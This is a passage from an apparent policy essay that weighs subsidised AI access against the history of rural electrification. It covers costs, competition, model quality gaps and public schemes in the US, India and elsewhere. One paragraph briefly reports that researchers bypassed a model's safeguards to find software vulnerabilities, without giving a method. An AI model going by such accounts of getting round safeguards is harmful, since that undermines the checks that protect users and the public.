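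Besides access, both programmes provided set hours for practice and the devices or the room, and in Nigeria a teacher was in charge. An experiment in Turkey suggests that such support matters a great deal. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two versions of GPT-4, or neither, while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one. When the researchers took it away for the exam, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it, apparently because they had been copying its answers. The second version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127 percent and did little or no harm in the exam.

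Electrification has no real equivalent to the ordinary chatbot in this experiment, because a lamp that helps a child read doesn't leave her a worse reader when the power goes off. A government that bought every student a chatbot subscription and did nothing else could raise their homework marks while reducing how much they learned.

### Learning by using

People get better at using AI with practice, so those who start late could be at a disadvantage. PPC Land, summarising Anthropic's March data, reports that experienced Claude users succeed at their tasks about 10 percent more often than new ones, and that the gap is growing. Part of the gap may be selection, since people who get poor results tend to give up before they become experienced.

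Farm families in Mississippi who got electricity late caught up quickly, helped by better appliances and their neighbours' example. People who start using AI in 2028 will presumably also have better tools and more examples to follow, so they may not stay behind for long. For an individual, the main loss may be the benefit missed in the meantime. A business could lose more if its competitors use those years to take its customers.

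### Who keeps what AI earns

The trials measured sales, speed and test scores, but not who ends up with the money. A Kenyan shopkeeper who earns 15 percent more keeps the extra money, as a farmer who owned his land did. A support agent who resolves 15 percent more problems an hour is more like a tenant farmer. Unless her employer raises her pay, the gain goes to the company or its customers, and the study wasn't designed to find out which.

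Evidence on wages is thin but not encouraging. Fortune (2026), reviewing research from Wall Street, reports that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment but appears to be slowing wage growth, most of all for the lowest-paid workers in the most exposed jobs. It also argues that companies used AI as cover to raise prices while holding wages flat. That claim is harder to accept, because high inflation and weak competition could produce the same profits without AI.

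In Groundwork Collaborative's survey of American workers, 51 percent thought the benefits of AI at work would go only or mostly to owners and executives, while 6 percent thought most or all would go to workers. Forty-six percent of people with degrees expected AI to improve their own work, compared with 19 percent of people with a high-school education.

Workers who already use AI often say that it helps them. In the American Job Quality Study, regular users reported working faster and finding more creative solutions, though the benefits were uneven (Revell, 2026, *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits*). Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage records and found that the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30 percent of that sample but only 4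 percent of American employment, and the sample didn't include people who had tried Claude and stopped using it.

Even the self-employed may not keep their gains for long. The Kenyan trial gave an adviser to a few hundred owners in a country with millions of small businesses, so an owner who improved could take customers from others who had no adviser. If every shop on the street had one, some of those gains would cancel out, and competition would turn some of the rest into lower prices for customers. This might be better for poor people as a whole, since far more of them buy from small shops than own one.

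## Where AI access differs from a grid connection

The fifth premise of the precedent argument is that AI access resembles a grid connection in the respects that made the other four premises true. A chatbot needs no poles, for example, but that difference matters only if poles help to explain why companies passed farmers over, why public lending worked or why farmers gained. One way to test the premise is to ask, for each difference, which of the other premises it affects.

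### What the money pays for

The REA's loans went mostly on power lines, which are a one-off cost, and cooperative members paid for the electricity they used each month.

AI also has huge one-off costs for training models and building data centres. But a company trains a model once for the whole world, and a user in a remote village adds no more to that cost than a user in a city. Each question she asks does require some computing, though. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) writes that each ChatGPT prompt briefly uses something like a whole rack of computers. He pays OpenAI $20 a month and still loses access for several hours or even days after heavy use. Five times the allowance would cost him $100 a month.

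A government that wants to subsidise AI therefore has less to lend for than the REA had. Phone masts and data cables suit the REA's method, because they cost a lot at first and customers can pay for them over many years. Computing doesn't, because paying for people's AI use is more like providing South Africa's free monthly kilowatt-hours, which the government has to buy again every month. The REA's repayment record is good evidence for the second premise, that subsidy can reach places that are expensive to serve at a bearable public cost, if the subsidy pays for rural networks, but hardly any evidence for it if the subsidy pays for tokens.

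Falling prices could make this matter less. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price firms pay per token fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, based on spending data from the company Ramp. But people buy more as prices fall. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Bain, a consultancy, that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450 percent. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens would make the bill 2.75 times as large. Bain's analysts attribute the increase to companies feeling compelled to upgrade to newer models and to agents using more tokens on each request. A government would have saved money that year if it had promised a fixed number of tokens, but would have paid far more if it had promised to keep up with ordinary business use.

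### Tokens and kilowatt-hours

Electricity programmes could measure what they delivered in kilowatt-hours, and the token looks like the obvious equivalent for AI. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) makes the best case for it. A token is three or four characters of English text, and producing one requires a neural network calculation that uses electricity and gives off heat. Tokens are therefore physical and countable, and the paper uses them to compare very different activities in a single unit, as the physicist David MacKay did with the kilowatt-hour.

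Counting tokens is useful for adding up the demand for computing. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an energy-based estimate for 2028 of 225,000 tokens a day for every person in the world, or 225 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. In mid-2024 the world was using about 125 tokens per person per day.

The same budget can be generous for someone who asks questions but useless for someone who needs an agent. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* cites a finding that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot conversation. If an ordinary conversation takes 1,000 tokens, one agent's job takes a million, or more than four days of one person's budget.

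A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy from any power station, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model and may be worth much more to the user. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) points out that no single price captures all tokens. The same sentence also takes more tokens in many languages than in English, so a fixed allowance can provide less help to people who don't use English.

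The kilowatt-hour is also an imperfect measure of benefit. An old refrigerator uses more electricity than a new one and keeps food no colder, but a household can replace the refrigerator without changing its power supply. An AI supplier provides both the computing and the model that makes it useful. A public promise of AI access therefore has to specify the quality of the model as well as the number of tokens.

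Most people use AI through free tiers or flat-rate subscriptions rather than buying tokens. Public data on token use are also limited. The 380 trillion tokens in a study that Rosalsky describes represent only about 2 percent of monthly global use, and they come from a service that attracts heavy users looking for low prices.

### Nothing to build for people already online

Anthropic could make a new model available to more people in three days than any electricity supplier could have connected, because those people already had phones or computers and an internet connection. After the REA had been lending for nine years, its borrowers served fewer than 900,000 farms. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Far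 fewer had presumably used it by then, so the figure is closer to a count of connections than of use.

This weakens the first premise, that the market is late to bring a general-purpose technology to places that are poor and costly to serve. Distance adds almost nothing to the cost of serving people who are already online. But about a third of people in the Global South are offline. A phone company deciding whether to build a mast for 40 scattered households faces much the same calculation as a power company did in 1930, so the history of rural electrification applies quite directly to that decision.

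The REA had to work district by district because crews, poles and loans were limited. A government could give everyone who is online an AI subscription on the same day, so it would need another reason to work in stages, such as finding out whether the first users benefit before it pays for more.

### One power line, many AI companies

A local power line is a natural monopoly. One company can serve a place more cheaply than two, because a second line along the same road would roughly double the cost of reaching the same farms. Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026) adds that electric utilities need a lot of coordination, plan over long periods and earn their returns slowly, which makes competition a poor fit. A farmer turned down by the local company usually had no other company to ask.

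Someone who wants AI has many suppliers to choose from. Rosalsky describes OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from dozens of companies. Competition has already changed subscribers' terms. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but in July 2026 it kept the model in the more expensive ones. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) thinks that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the original plan untenable.

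This weakens the first premise further. In the 1930s the threat of a competitor seems to have helped considerably to get lines built, but the REA had to finance that competitor, whereas AI companies already have rivals. They also have less reason to fear cream-skimming, because a company that loses its best customers in a district isn't left paying for an underused line.

Languages are a partial exception, because companies have less reason to improve their models in languages whose speakers are poor. If area coverage has an equivalent in AI, it is probably a rule that suppliers must serve languages whose speakers are few or poor, as well as widely spoken ones.

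Competition may not last, either. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like the ones that hit the railroads could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Free chatbots would then be at risk, since each use costs the company money and a company with fewer rivals has less need of them to attract users. Regulators normally limit the prices of American power companies that have a monopoly, but not those of AI companies.

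### The same current, but different models

Neighbours on one power line receive the same current. A sharecropper might have only one bulb, but it shone as brightly as the same bulb in the landlord's house. AI companies, by contrast, sell stronger and weaker versions of their service. Willison reports that from July 20, subscribers to Anthropic's Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could use Fable 5 for up to half of their allowance. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits to use it, although Anthropic gave them $100 of credit to start with.

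"Everyone has access to AI" can be true even when the AI people can use differs greatly. Whether this matters depends on what they use it for. For example, two imaginary shopkeepers, Rosa and Karim, each make $2,000 a month. Rosa uses a free basic model to plan her orders, and wastes $100 less stock. Karim pays $100 a month for a frontier agent, which runs on the strongest model available. It checks prices every night and bargains with suppliers, which saves him $300.

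If Rosa and Karim have shops in different towns, both are better off. If their shops are on the same street, Karim can use his savings to lower his prices. Suppose he wins customers who were worth $150 a month to Rosa.

| Monthly profit | Rosa | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Different towns | $2,100 | $2,200 |
| Same street | $1,950 | $2,350 |
| Same street, and the government buys Rosa the agent | $2,300 | $2,200 |

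Rosa's absolute gain from access to the free model is $100 in either place, because without it she would make $1,850 on the same street. But she ends up poorer than before either of them had AI, because she has fallen behind Karim. A survey about whether AI helped her would find that it did, even though her income had fallen.

The last row shows the effect of a subsidy. The agent costs the government $100 a month and raises Rosa's profit by $350, but $150 of that is business she wins back from Karim. Together the two shops gain $200, so the net benefit is $100. In practice, competition would probably push both of them to pass some of their savings on to customers.

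Farmers had less reason to worry about falling behind their neighbours. A farmer who sold cotton on the world market lost almost nothing when the farm next door got an electric motor. Once he was connected, he could buy the same motor and run it on the same current. Rosa's basic model, by contrast, can't do what Karim's agent does, however well she uses it.

### What happened when agents bargained

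Karim's savings are invented, but there is some evidence that stronger models get better deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for used goods among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained on their behalf without checking back. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

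For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the results. So Rosa might not realise that she needed a better model, and she couldn't make up for a weak one with tougher instructions.

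This was a small experiment among volunteers who work for an AI company, and that company earns more when customers choose its stronger models. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar result in simulated consumer markets, where people with weaker agents lost money to those with stronger ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tested nine models in supply-chain bargaining, had more mixed results. Stronger models generally created more value, but the basic, mid-tier and flagship models didn't fall into neat groups. The flagship models also took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the basic ones, which is a disadvantage when delay costs money.

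### AI as an opponent or a replacement

Relative strength matters even more in contests with a winner and a loser. Frazier worries most about the courts, where landlords usually hire lawyers and tenants usually don't. He cites a finding that immigrants with a lawyer are 35 percentage points less likely to lose a deportation case. Some of that gap may exist because lawyers choose stronger cases. But if lawyers cause much of it, the finding is encouraging for basic AI access, because the government has lawyers too. It would suggest that someone with no help can gain a lot from competent help, even against a better-equipped opponent.

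AI can also do the work that its user sells. Suppose Rosa earns extra money by translating letters for her neighbours. Once they all have a free chatbot, they will stop paying her, however she uses her own. Electrification rarely took away a farmer's income in this way. Electric machines replaced some hired labour, but the farmer still owned the farm and its crop. A programme that gives AI to everyone will therefore leave some people with less income because their customers have it too.

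These differences weaken the third premise, that people gain from being connected, because a person can use AI well and still end up poorer. They strengthen the claim in the fourth premise that getting access late harms people, because a rival may be using AI while they wait.

Another difference supports the fourth premise. Landlords could take some of the value of electricity because it came with the house, but an AI account belongs to the person and moves with them. If AI is equally available everywhere, it gives no piece of land an advantage, so landowners can't capture most of its benefit through higher rents or land prices. Employers are more likely to take a share, by asking for more work at the same pay.

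### Latecomers

A farm connected in 1948 received the same kind of current as one connected in 1938, whereas AI models change within months. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model during the December 2025 market, and by the following June the company had released three newer versions of Opus and then Fable 5.

This can make late access only a small disadvantage. The blog post *tokens too cheap to meter* (jyn, 2026) predicts that within three to six years, ordinary computers will run models as good as the best ones of September 2026. Its claim that the price of AI is falling by several orders of magnitude a year is hard to reconcile with the 41 percent drop over six months, although that figure comes from firms' average bills, which mix old and new models and so don't track the price of a fixed level of ability. Even if it takes a few years longer than predicted, people who wait will eventually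 pay very little for what now costs others $100 a month.

By then, the people who paid will have something better. This hardly matters for a student who needs help with fractions, since a model that explains them well today will still do so in 2030. It matters a lot for Rosa, because she is competing with whatever Karim uses that year. Rapid change therefore makes late access less harmful for absolute gains, but not for relative ones. A subsidy that guaranteed Rosa the 2026 model would lose its value as Karim, on the same street, kept upgrading.

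Because AI changes quickly, evidence about it also goes out of date. The REA could learn in 1938 how much power a refrigerator used and still rely on the answer in 1945. By the time a government has finished a careful trial of an AI tutor or adviser, the model it tested will be several generations old.

### Wiring and appliances, or language and skill

To use electricity, people also had to buy wiring and appliances. AI users need a phone and a data plan, but most of their other needs cannot simply be bought. They must know a language the model handles well, have some skill in using the model, and trust its answers when they are right but not when they are wrong.

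Unlike electricity, AI can teach people to use it. The REA had to send home economists around the country to demonstrate electric stoves, but a new user can ask a chatbot what it is good for, ask again if the answer is confusing, and get examples from her own trade. She can also ask for help with other complements, such as filling in a loan application. AI may therefore need much less outside support than electricity did.

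The objection is right about basic skills but overstated about judgement. In the Kenyan trial, weaker business owners got much the same advice as stronger ones but used it badly. A chatbot can warn people to check its answers, but a shop owner who can't recognise bad advice may not notice when her check is flawed. People in Anthropic's market who got worse deals didn't realise it, so they had no reason to ask for a lesson. Self-teaching also works badly in languages the model handles badly, whose speakers most need the teaching.

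The third premise therefore has about as much support as it had after the electricity studies, though AI's complements cost less and are probably harder for a government to provide.

### How fast organisations change

Many of the complements that make AI useful belong to organisations rather than individuals. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. For instance, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to run them.

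*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal" ones. If that view is right, the comparison with electricity is a good one, and a few years' delay in access may do less harm than it seems to. A clinic that gets AI in 2029 may not be far behind one that got it in 2026 and spent three years working out how to use it. A subsidy for access alone would also do little for a clinic that couldn't reorganise its work.

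The opposite view is that sufficiently powerful AI will overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism and attribute it to many heads of AI companies, some of whom predict a century of progress within a few years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. It argues that superintelligent AI could bring changes on a quite different scale.

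An advocate of subsidised access might welcome the view that AI could take over decisions about how it is used, because it makes delay look much more dangerous. But this view also weakens the precedent. People always decided how to use electricity, so a technology that made those decisions itself would have little in common with the REA's power lines. The advocate therefore can't easily use both the history of electrification and the claim that AI is unlike anything before it.

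The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. Trials in poor countries fit the first view, since gains depended on the person and the setting, but those trials used much weaker models than those of late 2026. Kapoor and colleagues' argument also applies less to small businesses than to hospitals. Karim can start using an agent tomorrow without anyone's permission, so competition between small traders could change quickly even if large institutions change slowly.

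### Who can switch it off

A power company can disconnect a household, but an ordinary meter doesn't record what the electricity is used for, and the company can't refuse to power a sewing machine while allowing a radio. An AI company can record how its service is used and refuse particular uses. Anthropic requires data from customers' use of Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and it screens requests automatically. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the screening blocks a request, the company tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A new filter in June increased the number of harmless coding requests that the screening blocked.

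Governments can also restrict access to AI. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that US citizens lost access even though the order in theory allowed them to keep it.

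The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of them, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic added the new filter, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

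The restriction probably did little practical harm to most users, because Anthropic's other models kept working and other companies sold comparable ones. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that these alternatives made the restriction hard to sustain. But a wider order could cover every American company's best models at once. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes US practice as de facto licensing, under a framework that the administration had not published by October.

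This affects the second premise, because public money is less certain to buy something lasting. An REA cooperative owned its lines, and nobody in another country could suddenly turn them off. If Kenya paid for its citizens to use an American model, the service would depend on the supplier and the US government. Kenya could reduce the risk by dealing with several companies, or by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A cooperative that ran such a model would be much more like an REA cooperative of the 1930s, although it would have to pay for the computers and might have to accept a weaker model.

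### Which differences matter most

A difference matters to the argument if it changes what the history can support. On that test, the order is roughly this:

| Rank | Difference | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI use costs money each time | removes most of the historical support for the second premise |
| 2 | Fast delivery and competing suppliers | weaken the first premise for people already online |
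| 3 | Unequal models and rivalry between users | weaken the third premise, but make lateness more costly |
| 4 | Suppliers and governments can withdraw the service | makes the second premise less secure |
| 5 | Rapid change | makes lateness cheaper for some uses but not for others |
| 6 | Different complements | leaves the third premise about as conditional as before |

Cost is the most important difference because better or more widely available models wouldn't remove it. Only a very large fall in price relative to use would. Advocates can avoid this problem by asking for loans for rural networks and devices instead of free tokens, a narrower proposal with much better historical support.

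The order of the next two is more open to dispute. Someone who thinks AI will matter mainly in markets and courtrooms would rank rivalry above speed and competition. On this view, the market leaves a gap in frontier agents rather than basic chatbots, and the first premise regains much of its force, because poor people may get those agents years after their rivals do. A government outside the United States could also reasonably rank control higher, especially if it planned to run schools or clinics on a single American model.

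## Schemes and proposals for subsidised AI access

The history of electrification suggests five questions about any plan to subsidise AI: who gets access first, what the subsidy covers, who pays and for how long, which complementary goods and services people get, and who controls the service. Americans have already cited the REA as a precedent for spending on rural broadband, and some of what followed resembles subsidised AI more closely than anything from the 1930s.

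### What broadband's advocates forgot about the REA

President Biden's announcement of his American Jobs Plan in March 2021 included the line "Broadband internet is the new electricity". He and other politicians cited the REA as a precedent for public spending on rural networks. Christopher Ali, a telecommunications scholar at Penn State, argues in *The Legacy of the Rural Electrification Act* that most people who cite this precedent misread the history. He says they remember the REA as a bank and forget that it helped farmers set up and run their own utilities.

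Broadband money mostly went to big companies instead. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission awarded the ten largest telecoms companies $1.5 billion a year for five years. In return, they had to build very little, and the speeds required were already out of date. Some still didn't meet the requirements. More than 100 smaller companies, many of them cooperatives, shared $1 billion a year on stricter terms. Eighteen states had also banned or obstructed broadband services run by towns, largely because cable and phone companies lobbied them to.

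Morris Cooke had expected power companies to do most of the work of rural electrification, and they did a good deal of it, so Ali slightly oversimplifies when he writes that Cooke preferred public bodies and cooperatives from the start. But Ali is right that ownership affected how people spent the money. A cooperative's members had to repay its loan, so they had much more reason to check the work than a telecoms company with a federal grant did. A large federal contract with three or four leading AI developers would have the same weakness as the grant.

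### A subsidy for monthly bills

Congress funded two broadband subsidies in its 2021 infrastructure law. One of them, the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP), took $30 a month off a poor household's internet bill, or up to $75 on tribal land, and offered up to $100 towards a laptop or tablet. Households could choose any participating company and switch later. More than 23 million households signed up, about one in six in the US.

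The Affordable Connectivity Program gave low-income US households a discount on broadband. At $30 a month each, discounts for 23 million households cost $8.3 billion a year, and Congress had provided $14.2 billion in total. The FCC stopped taking new applicants in February 2024, and the discount ended at the start of June after Congress didn't add more money.

In an FCC survey of people in the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP), 68 percent said they had had no internet service or only inconsistent service before joining. The other third presumably had steady service already, so the discount mainly left them with more money for other things. The share who didn't depend on the discount may have been larger. Charter, a cable company with about five million ACP customers, lost 149,000 internet customers in the quarter when the discount ended, and mostly blamed the end of the programme. That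 loss equals only 3 percent of its ACP customers, but it understates the harm, since Charter offered people cheaper deals to stay, more may have left later, and some families must have cut other spending to keep their service.

The ACP is a better precedent for subsidised AI use than the REA. It gave poor people a portable allowance for a service that costs money every month, and it depended on continued funding from Congress. When the money ran out, only the laptops and tablets it had bought remained, whereas an REA cooperative still had its power lines after it stopped borrowing.

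### A subsidy for building networks

The other subsidy in the 2021 law, the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), pays for construction. It has $42.45 billion and has been very slow to spend it. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the programme's preference for fibre-optic cable and made every state choose its contractors again, even where the Biden administration had already approved a plan. Quinlan (2026) reports in *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals* that the government approved the last plan, from Illinois, in August 2026, nearly five years after Congress approved the money. By comparison, the share of American farms with electricity more than doubled in the REA's first five years.

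The 56 plans cover 3.79 million homes and businesses at a cost of $18.19 billion, or about $4,800 each (Neenan, 2026, *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend*). Fibre will reach 63 percent of them and satellite 22 percent. Choosing cheaper technology left roughly $21 billion over. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that the agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), would use some of it for a new round of grants in places that earlier rounds had missed. States received lists of these places in November, at the start of a nine-month process (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*), so the grants should follow in summer 2027.

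BEAD gives priority to places without a network, as a coverage programme should, but it has done much less to help people connect. Jessica Dine writes in *We Have the Tools to Head Off the Newest Digital Divide* that the satellite company Starlink won bids to serve 470,000 locations, then asked states to pay once service was available instead of tying payments to the number of subscribers. Starlink charges $80 a month, which many rural families can't afford. A state that agreed would be paying for coverage in the hope that people would connect, as Kenya did when it ran power lines to schools.

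Dine, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, wants states to spend leftover BEAD money on devices, monthly bills and training, including in how to use AI. Libraries, schools and local helpers called digital navigators already teach people to get online, and she argues that adding AI training would cost very little compared with construction. Congress allowed this kind of spending, but NTIA suspended it. In June 2026 the agency's head promised new rules by the end of the summer. None had appeared by September, when Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that states would have to keep waiting.

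The United States is paying to build networks to people's homes after it stopped helping poor people with their internet bills. The $21 billion would have funded the Affordable Connectivity Program at its largest size for about two and a half years.

### India's free subscriptions

The largest AI giveaways so far have come from companies rather than governments. From November 4, 2025, OpenAI gave anyone in India who signed up a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users*, 2025). Google and the phone company Jio offered 18 months of Google AI Pro, normally priced at ₹35,100 (Bordoloi, *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, 2025). Perplexity, an AI search company, gave its Pro plan to customers of Jio's rival Airtel.

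The companies paid for this to win customers. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, writes on Scroll.in that Perplexity wanted people to adopt its product quickly. He adds that the offer would help the company raise more money, and that its valuation rose after the launch.

These offers are now ending. Jio stopped giving the subscription to new users in November 2026 (Chouhan, *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*, 2026). The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended the same month, and subscriptions renew at ₹399 (a little under $5) a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026).

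It's too early to know how many people will pay, but there are signs that many won't. OpenAI's managing director for India said in November that the country had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other, and that the number had doubled since January. He also described the difficulty of turning that use into paid subscriptions (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly offered some subscribers who tried to cancel ChatGPT Go three months at ₹99 a month, a quarter of the usual price. The offer could appear after they complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as their alternative (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026).

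Advertising is another way to cover the cost. In *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, Gupta (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would show adverts to users of both tiers, though not next to conversations about health or politics. Go subscribers would therefore see adverts even if they paid the full ₹399.

For people who were already online, the Indian offers are strong evidence against the precedent argument's first premise, that the market is late to reach poor places. A company made a paid service free in a country of 1.4 billion people about three months after launching it there. But the offers did not help anyone without a phone or a data plan, and they included no training. Jio's offer required an unlimited 5G plan and at first went only to customers aged 18 to 25, who were probably among the easiest people in India to reach.

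The companies also decided how long the offers would last. The article on Scroll.in compares them with Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave free access to a small selection of websites. India's telecoms regulator banned that kind of pricing in 2016. A chatbot subscription is much less restrictive, but when the offer ends, someone who has organised her work around one company's free model has to pay, switch or go without.

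### Governments as customers

A few governments have bought or arranged AI tools for schools. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 and planned to cover 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades and 3,000 teachers. In December 2025, El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that they would bring xAI's Grok chatbot to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years.

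Estonia's plan provides the complements to AI access better than El Salvador's, because it includes teacher training. The trials in Nigeria and Turkey suggest that such support matters more than the number of accounts. Estonia is also an easy place to start, because it is rich and nearly all its schools and students are online. El Salvador's plan would reach many more poor students, but it depends on one supplier.

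Neither scheme has yet produced good evidence that students learn more. Both could, because they give access in stages, and the schools or year groups still waiting can serve as a comparison. Given the Turkish results, a rise in homework marks wouldn't be enough to show that students had learned more.

Public buyers can get large discounts. California State University agreed in 2025 to pay about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for more than 500,000 students and staff. That is roughly $1.80 per person per month, compared with $20 for an individual subscription. Many of those people will rarely use their accounts, so serving them all costs OpenAI much less than serving 500,000 frequent users would.

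The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed with Sam Altman a deal to give the whole country ChatGPT Plus. It could have cost up to £2 billion, and Kyle reportedly never took the idea very seriously. If £2 billion covered one year, it comes to about £29 for each of 69 million people, an eighth of what a subscriber pays. The government would have had to pay again the next year to keep the access.

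### Cheap computing for developers

India's government subsidises the specialised processors that developers use to train and run AI models. It rents them out through the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years. By late 2025 the mission offered about 38,000 processors at an average of around ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar, with the government covering up to 40 percent of the cost. Start-ups, researchers and students can apply. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages, received 4,096 of the most powerful processors for six months.

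This is a subsidy for producers, so a farmer in Bihar benefits only if someone builds a service she can use. But it may supply good models in languages whose speakers are poor, a complement that the market neglects. People can also keep running such a model after the grant ends.

The scheme also gives India more control, because a domestic developer can run its model on computers in the country. Like the REA's early lending, though, it favours people who know how to apply. The government could partly fix this by paying for models in particular languages rather than waiting for proposals.

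### The token floor

Frazier's token floor would give people access to AI much as the ACP gave them access to the internet. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified providers. Each American would get a monthly allocation of tokens to spend on any certified model. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of large frontier developers, or from the Universal Service Fund, which uses payments from phone companies to support rural networks, school internet connections and discounted phone service.

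Portability is the best part of the design. Someone who dislikes one model can take her allowance elsewhere, so companies have to compete for it, and no single supplier could cut everyone off. Frazier compares this choice to choosing a bank.

An allowance measured in tokens would be hard to run, because a token from a strong model can cost many times as much as one from a weak model. If people could use five million tokens on any model, nearly everyone would pick the strongest, and the government would have little control over its bill. An allowance in dollars would cap the bill and still let people choose. With $10 a month, they could get a lot of help from a basic model or a little from a frontier one.

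Both sources of funding would be cross-subsidies. Developers would probably pass some of the charge on to their paying customers. Cross-subsidy should work better here than it did for Bihar's electricity utilities, because many businesses can pay more for AI than it costs to supply. A 6 percent charge on $100 billion of revenue would raise $6 billion.

The Universal Service Fund is a worse source. It spends roughly $8 billion a year, so $6 billion would take three-quarters of its budget. Some of that money now helps poor people get online. Broadband Breakfast reported in August 2026 on a survey of people who receive the fund's phone and internet discount. The great majority of respondents rationed their data and said they would lose service without the discount. Ending it to pay for AI tokens would leave some of them without the connection they need to use the tokens.

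Frazier doesn't propose to start with the poorest people or to supply training. His floor covers everyone at once and has no end date.

### What a token floor would cost

The yearly cost is the number of people × tokens per person per month × the price per token × 12. With 50 million people, 5 million tokens each and a price of $2 per million tokens, it comes to:

50 million × 5 × $2 × 12 = $6 billion

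These inputs are only illustrative. Five million tokens would be enough for about 5,000 short exchanges with a chatbot, or perhaps five long jobs by a coding agent. Giving the same allowance to all 340 million or so Americans would cost about $41 billion a year.

The table repeats the calculation for 50 million people with real prices. Developers charge less for input, the text given to a model, than for output, the text it generates. The token rows use list prices from late 2025 and an assumed mix of four-fifths input and one-fifth output. The two subscription rows use 2026 prices.

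| What each person gets | Price per million tokens | Cost per person per month | Cost for 50 million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens, illustrative price | $2.00 | $10 | $6 billion |
| 5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano (very basic) | $0.12 | $0.60 | $0.4 billion |
| 5 million tokens, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 (basic) | $1.80 | $9 | $5.4 billion |
| 5 million tokens, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (frontier at the time) | $9.00 | $45 | $27 billion |
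| ChatGPT Go, at its Indian price | – | under $5 | under $3 billion |
| Anthropic's cheaper Max plan, with some use of Fable 5 | – | $100 | $60 billion |

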